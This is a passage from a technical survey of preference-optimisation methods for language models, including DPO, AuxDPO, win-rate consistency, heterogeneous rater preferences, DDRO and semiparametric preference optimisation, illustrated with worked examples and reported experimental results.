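With balanced counts, DPO favours the best response and the average reward rises. When 50 of the 60 comparisons are between $y_1$ and $y_3$, DPO makes the best response less likely, because only a positive $\theta$ ranks $y_1$ above $y_3$, and the average reward falls below its starting value. More data in the same proportions would not help, since both policies are exact minimisers of the expected loss.

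The harm comes from using ranking error as the target, because it weights each pair by its frequency in the data and ignores the size of the reward difference. The surrogate loss does not cause the harm. In both cases DPO picks the sign of $\theta$ with the lower ranking error, so its ranking regret within the class is zero, and a method that minimised the ranking error directly would make the same choice. On the unbalanced data, an unrestricted function could reach a ranking error of 25.6%, which is 10 points lower than the best in the class. This difference is a minimisability gap that no loss can remove.

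An inconsistent surrogate can even do better here. Suppose we vary the number of comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_3$ and keep five for each of the other two pairs. A positive $\theta$ has the lower ranking error from 14 comparisons onwards, but DPO's $\theta$ doesn't become positive until 19, because the score difference between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is $2\theta$, which gives that pair twice the effect on $\theta$. From 14 to 18 comparisons, DPO has a higher ranking error than necessary, and as a result its average reward is above 1.

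IPO switches at the same point but moves less far in either direction, with average rewards of 0.969 on the unbalanced data and 1.03 on the balanced data.

Two-stage RLHF can't lower the average reward in this way if its reward model is accurate and the policy class contains the reference policy. RLHF maximizes average reward minus a KL penalty. The reference policy's penalty is zero, so the best policy's average reward minus its penalty is at least the reference policy's average reward. The penalty is never negative, so the best policy's average reward is at least as high. In practice, the reward model is a restricted network too, so it may not be accurate.

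The drop in average reward depends on $\beta$. DPO's solution here is $\theta=0.40/\beta$, so at $\beta=10$ the average reward only falls to 0.987. Gopalan and colleagues state their general result for large $\beta$, where the policy stays near the reference and a linear approximation is accurate. The direction of the error is therefore well established, but the error is small when $\beta$ is large.

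DPO has a guarantee about reward if the policy class contains the optimal policy. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies log-linear policies, in which a response's log-probability is a linear function of $d$ features plus a normalising constant. With $n$ comparisons and a reference policy whose responses cover the features well, the shortfall in average reward shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. If labels flip at random with a known probability $\varepsilon$, a corrected loss keeps this rate, but the shortfall is larger by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With a flip rate of 20%, DPO needs about 2.8 times as much data to reach the same shortfall. The guarantee doesn't apply to the three-response policy, which is also log-linear with $d=1$, because its class doesn't contain the optimal policy.

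### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives DPO some extra freedom to fit the preferences without moving the policy. Close to the reference policy, the RLHF solution depends on the reward only through

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

averaged over prompts. This is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the average reward fastest. Two reward functions with the same direction and size lead to the same policy, even if they predict different preferences. AuxDPO therefore adds an offset $\delta(x,y)$ to each response's reward and trains the offsets together with the policy. It allows only offsets that contribute nothing to this sum.

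In the three-response example, $\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is 1, −1 and 0 for $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, so the condition is $\delta_1=\delta_2$. The offsets can raise $y_1$ and $y_2$ together relative to $y_3$, which the policy alone couldn't do. At $\beta=1$, an exact fit requires $\theta+\delta_1=1$ and $-\theta+\delta_1=2$, with $\delta_3=0$, which gives $\delta_1=1.5$ and $\theta=-0.5$. Because the fit is exact, the counts no longer affect the solution, and AuxDPO reaches an average reward of about 1.2 on both datasets.

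That is still short of the RLHF solution. At $\beta=1$, maximising average reward minus the KL penalty in this class gives $\theta\approx-1.0$ and an average reward of about 1.42. AuxDPO's guarantee holds only for large $\beta$, where the linear approximation is accurate.

For a language model trained on $n$ pairs, the exact condition has $2n$ unknown offsets and one equation for each of the model's $d$ trainable parameters. Gopalan and colleagues note that $n$ is typically much smaller than $d$. If the gradients of the training responses are linearly independent, the only solution sets every offset to zero, which is ordinary DPO. For large models, they replace the condition with a penalty computed on each batch and add a small term that rewards non-zero offsets. This term keeps the method from reducing to DPO, but the theorem doesn't cover the modified method.

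The method does well in experiments. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B answered the following shares of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question:

| Untrained | DPO | IPO | DPO-Positive | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |

DPO scored below the untrained model in five of the ten subjects listed, while AuxDPO never did. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, AuxDPO's lead over DPO shrank to about 5 points, 52.0% against 46.6%. In a separate test of whether the correct response had the higher score, AuxDPO led in nearly every comparison on three models, though IPO beat it once.

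AuxDPO's advantage was also large when training changed only the last layer or a small low-rank adapter. That fits the theory, because a smaller class is less likely to contain the true reward. But an offset for each response could also help by absorbing the effect of a wrong label, so that the policy doesn't have to fit it. An experiment with known rewards and a real language model would separate the two explanations. The extra gradients roughly tripled reserved memory on most of the processors used for the 8-billion-parameter model.

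### Higher log-ratio or higher probability

The reference policy in that example is uniform, so ordering responses by log-ratio or by probability gives the same result. In general, the two orders can differ. The low accuracies that Chen and colleagues measured in 2024 are for the order by probability.

Those accuracies are less damning than they look, because the ideal RLHF policy can fail the same test. By the formula for the optimal policy $\pi_r$, its odds of producing $y$ rather than $y'$ are the reference policy's odds multiplied by

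$$e^{(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))/\beta}.$$

A better response $y$ therefore ends up more likely than $y'$ only if

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y')\;>\;\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

If raters split 80 to 20, the left-hand side is $\log4$. At $\beta=1$, the condition fails once the reference policy makes the worse response more than 4 times as likely as the better one. At $\beta=0.1$, the limit is $4^{10}$, or about a million, which two responses of 200 tokens reach if the worse one is on average 7% more likely per token. IPO's best score difference on this pair is 3 at $\beta=0.1$, so its limit is a factor of only about 20.

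When the condition fails, DPO can minimise its loss on a pair while the policy still favours the worse response. The RLHF optimum also favours the worse response. With an unrestricted class and Bradley-Terry preferences, the two methods have the same solution whether or not the condition holds. The KL penalty works against making the better response more likely outright. Someone who wants that can lower $\beta$, add a constraint, or use a method such as SimPO that leaves out the reference policy.

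Both ways of ordering compare two recorded responses. Neither depends on how often the policy produces them, which can be almost never.

### Win rate

The *win rate* of a policy against an opponent is the probability that raters prefer a response sampled from the policy to one sampled from the opponent. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that it is the only evaluation that preference data can support by themselves. They impose two requirements:

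- If there is one prompt, and the policy and the opponent each have one fixed response, the score must rise with the probability that raters prefer the policy's response.
- The score of a mixture must be the matching average of the separate scores, whether we mix policies, opponents or sets of prompts.

They prove that every such score is a win rate, possibly after applying an increasing function $h$ to each preference probability. If $h$ is the log-odds function and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the score is the average reward minus a constant.

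Ranking accuracy on a fixed dataset fails the second requirement, since it doesn't change with the frequency at which the policy produces each response.

An objective is *win-rate consistent* if the policy that optimises it has the highest win rate available. It has *win-rate correspondence* if every improvement in the objective improves the win rate. With a KL penalty, consistency has the weaker meaning that the optimal policy has the highest win rate among policies no farther from the reference, and correspondence that a better objective value brings either a higher win rate or a smaller distance from the reference. Methods that directly maximise a win rate have both properties by construction. These include RLHF, if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and Nash learning from human feedback.

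Zhang and Ranganath conclude that DPO is consistent in the penalised sense, because it has the same target as RLHF, but that it lacks correspondence for two reasons. DPO trains on recorded pairs, so its loss can fall while probability moves to bad responses outside the data. Its loss also uses the log-likelihood of the labels rather than a win rate, so DPO would lack correspondence even with fresh samples from the current policy.

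In the unbalanced three-response data, raising $\theta$ from 0 to 0.40 lowers the average DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.669. But nothing the objective was supposed to improve gets better, since the win rate against the reference policy falls from 50% to 47.9% and the policy moves farther from the reference.

The same case shows that DPO's win-rate consistency also depends on the model class. The policy with $\theta=-0.40$ differs from DPO's solution only in swapping the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$, so it is exactly as far from the uniform reference, but its win rate is higher, at 53.2%. DPO therefore shares RLHF's target only if the class can reach that target.

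Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone fails both tests. If the data consist of pairs drawn from the starting model, Zhang and Ranganath prove that perfect training leads to a win rate of

$$\tfrac12+2\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{y}\big(\text{win rate of }y\big)\Big]$$

against that model, where $y$ is a response from the starting model. For our three responses and an unrestricted policy, this is 55.5%, while a policy that always answers $y_2$ would win 70.4% of the time. A starting model whose responses are all equally good leaves no room for improvement by this method.

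Without a KL penalty, win-rate consistency requires less than a correct ranking. Under Bradley-Terry, it is enough to find the best response, because a policy that always produces it has the highest win rate against every opponent. With a penalty, the best policy also depends on the sizes of the score differences, which a ranking doesn't determine. If preferences don't fit a single score, ranking correctly and maximizing win rate can conflict. In the example of A, B and C from the section on single scores, B does best against an opponent that picks at random, but A does best against an opponent that always answers B.

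Better theoretical properties did not lead to better results in Zhang and Ranganath's experiments. They tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on preferences from a trained judge model. On Anthropic's data, RLHF with a learned reward model reached win rates between 55% and 70% across four values of $\beta$. Replacing the reward model with the judge's preference probabilities brought the objective closer to the true one, but win rates fell to between 42% and 55%. Across all the versions they tried, the final training loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of $h$, the choice of $\beta$ or the accuracy of the preference estimates. A consistent objective helps little if policy-gradient training can't optimise it. For DPO, Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate instead of by loss.

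### When raters want different things

Win rates give a mild preference as much weight as a strong one if the probabilities are the same. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that raters belong to types, each with its own reward function, and that each type chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model based on its reward. The target policy maximises the reward averaged over types, minus the usual KL penalty.

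Shirali and colleagues average rewards across types because comparisons determine each type's reward only up to a constant. They prove that, under mild conditions, any rule other than a weighted average can order responses differently under two sets of rewards that fit the same preferences. This rules out, for example, maximising the reward of the worst-off type.

DPO does not converge to this target, because it orders responses by Borda score, and that order depends on which alternatives the data contain. Suppose two equally common types give three responses rewards of (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response is best. DPO also ranks it highest if the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two share the rest equally. If the third response makes up 4%, DPO ranks the first response highest.

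This sensitivity also appears in survey data. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for different groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appears could alter the Borda order in 306 of them, and the top option in 136. For half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability away from uniform was enough to alter the order.

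No other method can solve the problem from anonymous labels. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the first of two responses by 1 unit of reward, while 30% prefer the second by 4 units. The first response wins $0.7\times0.731+0.3\times0.018$, or 51.7%, of comparisons, but the second has the higher average reward by 0.5. A population in which everyone prefers the first by about 0.07 units produces the same data.

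Consistency becomes possible if a member of every type labels every pair. The loss that achieves it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. For any $z$, $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z)=e^z$. If $\Delta_k$ is the reward difference for type $k$ and there are $m$ types, the odds that a unanimous vote goes to the first response are

$$\prod_{k=1}^m\frac{\sigma(\Delta_k)}{\sigma(-\Delta_k)}=e^{\Delta_1+\dots+\Delta_m}=e^{m\bar\Delta},$$

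where $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference. Unanimous votes therefore follow a Bradley-Terry model in the average reward, scaled up by $m$. Applying the DPO loss to them with $m\beta$ in place of $\beta$ gives the right policy, provided the class contains it.

Discarding every split vote can remove most of the data. If each type independently has a 70% chance of preferring a given response, three types agree on 37% of pairs and ten types on only 2.8%. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss must ignore the split votes if it depends on the responses only through the policy and the reference. A method therefore has to give up consistency, data or direct training on preferences. They suggest giving up direct training and instead fitting a separate reward model for each type, averaging the models and relabelling the data with the result.

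Their other suggestion gives up exact consistency. DPO in effect replaces the average of $\sigma(\Delta_k)$ with $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. The first correction is $\tfrac12\sigma''(\bar\Delta)$ times the variance of $\Delta_k$ across types. Estimating this variance takes much less information, since pairs of labels known to come from the same person are enough.

In a test on Llama-3-8B with three artificial annotator types, which preferred long, short and medium texts, DPO's ranking agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and the unanimous-vote loss's ranking agreed on 71.7%. However, the experimenters redrew the votes for each pair until all three types agreed. This gave the unanimous-vote loss, which is the consistent one, a full-sized dataset, so the test did not show its main drawback, the loss of data when votes disagree.

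This kind of consistency neither implies ranking consistency nor follows from it. In the 70–30 example, the majority prefers the first response but the second has the higher average reward, so a method that succeeds by one standard must fail by the other.

### The distribution of good responses

Higuchi and Suzuki's method, DDRO, needs no rewards or comparisons, only responses that people have labelled good or bad. Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the distributions of good and bad responses, and $t$ the share that people label good. If the labelled responses come from the reference policy and $t$ is the same for every prompt, then

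$$\pi_{\text{ref}}=t\,p^++(1-t)\,p^-.$$

Any policy $\pi$ used as an estimate of $p^+$ implies the estimate $(\pi_{\text{ref}}-t\pi)/(1-t)$ of $p^-$. In the version Higuchi and Suzuki use as their practical starting point, training fits a classifier that separates good from bad responses, and the classifier's odds are the ratio of these two estimates. The expected loss is lowest only when $\pi=p^+$.

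Their main theorem bounds the squared distance between the trained policy and $p^+$. One part of the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The other is the lowest loss that the class can reach, so consistency again requires the class to contain the target. Both parts are divided by the square of the smallest probability that $p^+$ gives to any good response. A probability of one in a million would multiply the bound by $10^{12}$, and the smallest probability is far lower for long texts, so the theorem establishes convergence but not a useful rate.

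The target also departs less from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ than DPO's does. Since $t\,p^+$ can't exceed $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the ideal policy makes no response more than $1/t$ times as likely as it is under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If people label half of all responses good, no response can more than double in probability. If people prefer one response to another 80–20, DPO at $\beta=0.1$ would change the odds between the two by a factor of about a million.

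Ordinary fine-tuning on the good responses also converges to $p^+$, because the expected negative log-likelihood of samples from $p^+$ is lowest at $p^+$ itself. It needs neither the bad responses nor a constant $t$, so consistency alone is not a reason to prefer DDRO. DDRO can make better use of limited data, because the bad responses also carry information about $p^+$.

We can also apply DDRO to comparisons by labelling each winner good and each loser bad. If both responses are independent draws from the reference policy, $t$ is ½ for every prompt, so the assumption holds. A response's chance of a good label is then its average win rate, so the ratio $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ orders responses by Borda score. Unrestricted DPO converges to the same order with the same sampling, though dropping Bradley-Terry changes how far the policy moves. In the example of A, B and C, DDRO would also put B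 first.

In Higuchi and Suzuki's experiments on four models of up to 7 billion parameters, DDRO performed about as well as DPO or slightly better on five benchmarks, even though it ignored which responses were paired. The original loss produced sudden spikes in the gradient, so for these experiments they applied a function to each example's loss that flattens large values. The flattened loss need not have its minimum at $p^+$, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

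### An unknown link between reward and choice

Bradley-Terry assumes that preferences depend on a difference of rewards and that the function linking that difference to a probability is $\sigma$. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, keeps only the first assumption. The probability that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$ is then $F(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$ for some unknown increasing function $F$. The target is the policy with the highest average reward within a fixed divergence from the reference.

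The wrong link can distort DPO's scores badly. One of Kallus's simulations uses a link that averages two steep logistic curves, one shifted left by 1.5 and the other shifted right by 1.5. A reward difference of 1 then gives a preference probability of 56%, and a difference of 2 gives 94%. DPO treats the log-odds as the reward difference, so it would estimate the second difference as more than 11 times the first.

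If $F$ is symmetric and both responses are drawn from the same distribution, a response with a higher reward still has a higher win rate, and unrestricted DPO still ranks all responses correctly. The target here is the policy itself, which requires more than a correct ranking. Kallus makes the related point that knowing which response is better in every pair usually doesn't determine the policy, because very different rewards can have differences with the same signs.

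It may seem impossible to recover the rewards without knowing $F$, since stretching the rewards and compressing $F$ to match leaves the data unchanged. A uniform stretch does no harm, because the limit on divergence fixes the scale of the policy. An uneven stretch would, but the triangle condition rules it out. Suppose two sets of score differences fit the data equally well, so that one is $m(u)$ when the other is $u$. Both must add up along a chain of three responses, which requires

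$$m(u+v)=m(u)+m(v).$$

Any increasing function with this property is a multiple of $u$, so the comparisons determine the policy when there are at least three responses and enough variety in the data. The condition that makes this possible also keeps DPO from fitting inconsistent preferences.

Kallus offers three methods:

- PSPO fits the best increasing link for each candidate policy and keeps the policy with the highest likelihood. It converges to the optimal policy, but without a known rate.
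- OSPO estimates the link by a separate regression. For simple classes its error falls at close to $1/\sqrt n$, and errors in the estimated link enter only as products of small terms.
- RSPO compares comparisons. If one pair has a larger score difference than another, its preferred response should be more likely to win. RSPO maximises the share of such judgements that agree with the labels, also at close to $1/\sqrt n$ for simple classes.

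RSPO's objective is a step function, like the ranking error, so in practice it needs a surrogate too. Kallus uses the logistic loss on the sum of two score differences from different pairs,

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(u_i+u_j)}\big).$$

This weakens the guarantee considerably. The regret in RSPO's own objective is at most of the order of the square root of the surrogate regret, and the error in the scores is at most of the order of the square root of the regret in that objective, so the bound on the error shrinks like the fourth root of the surrogate regret. Halving the bound on the policy's error requires reducing the surrogate regret by a factor of 16, compared with 4 for DPO's square-root bound on the ranking.

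The fourth-root bound also doesn't establish consistency when $F$ isn't logistic, which is the case Kallus designed the method for. Bounds of this kind measure surrogate regret against all functions, and the best function under a logistic loss is the preference log-odds. When $F$ isn't logistic, the log-odds are a nonlinear function of the reward difference and violate the triangle condition, so no policy can bring the surrogate regret to zero.

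The simulation results are consistent with this. With 1,000 comparisons and a logistic link, all the methods did well. As the link moved away from logistic, DPO and the surrogate version of RSPO got worse, while PSPO barely changed and OSPO did best throughout. On Qwen3-0.6B, with simulated preferences and only four runs per setting, DPO again did worse as the link changed. The surrogate version of RSPO was the most stable of the new methods in that experiment, because PSPO and OSPO are harder to optimise at that scale.

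Kallus's theorems also assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy, so they do not solve the problem in the three-response example. Without that assumption, Kallus expects each method to approach its own best fit within the class. These fits can differ, and a policy that fits the preferences well may still earn a lower reward than another policy in the class.
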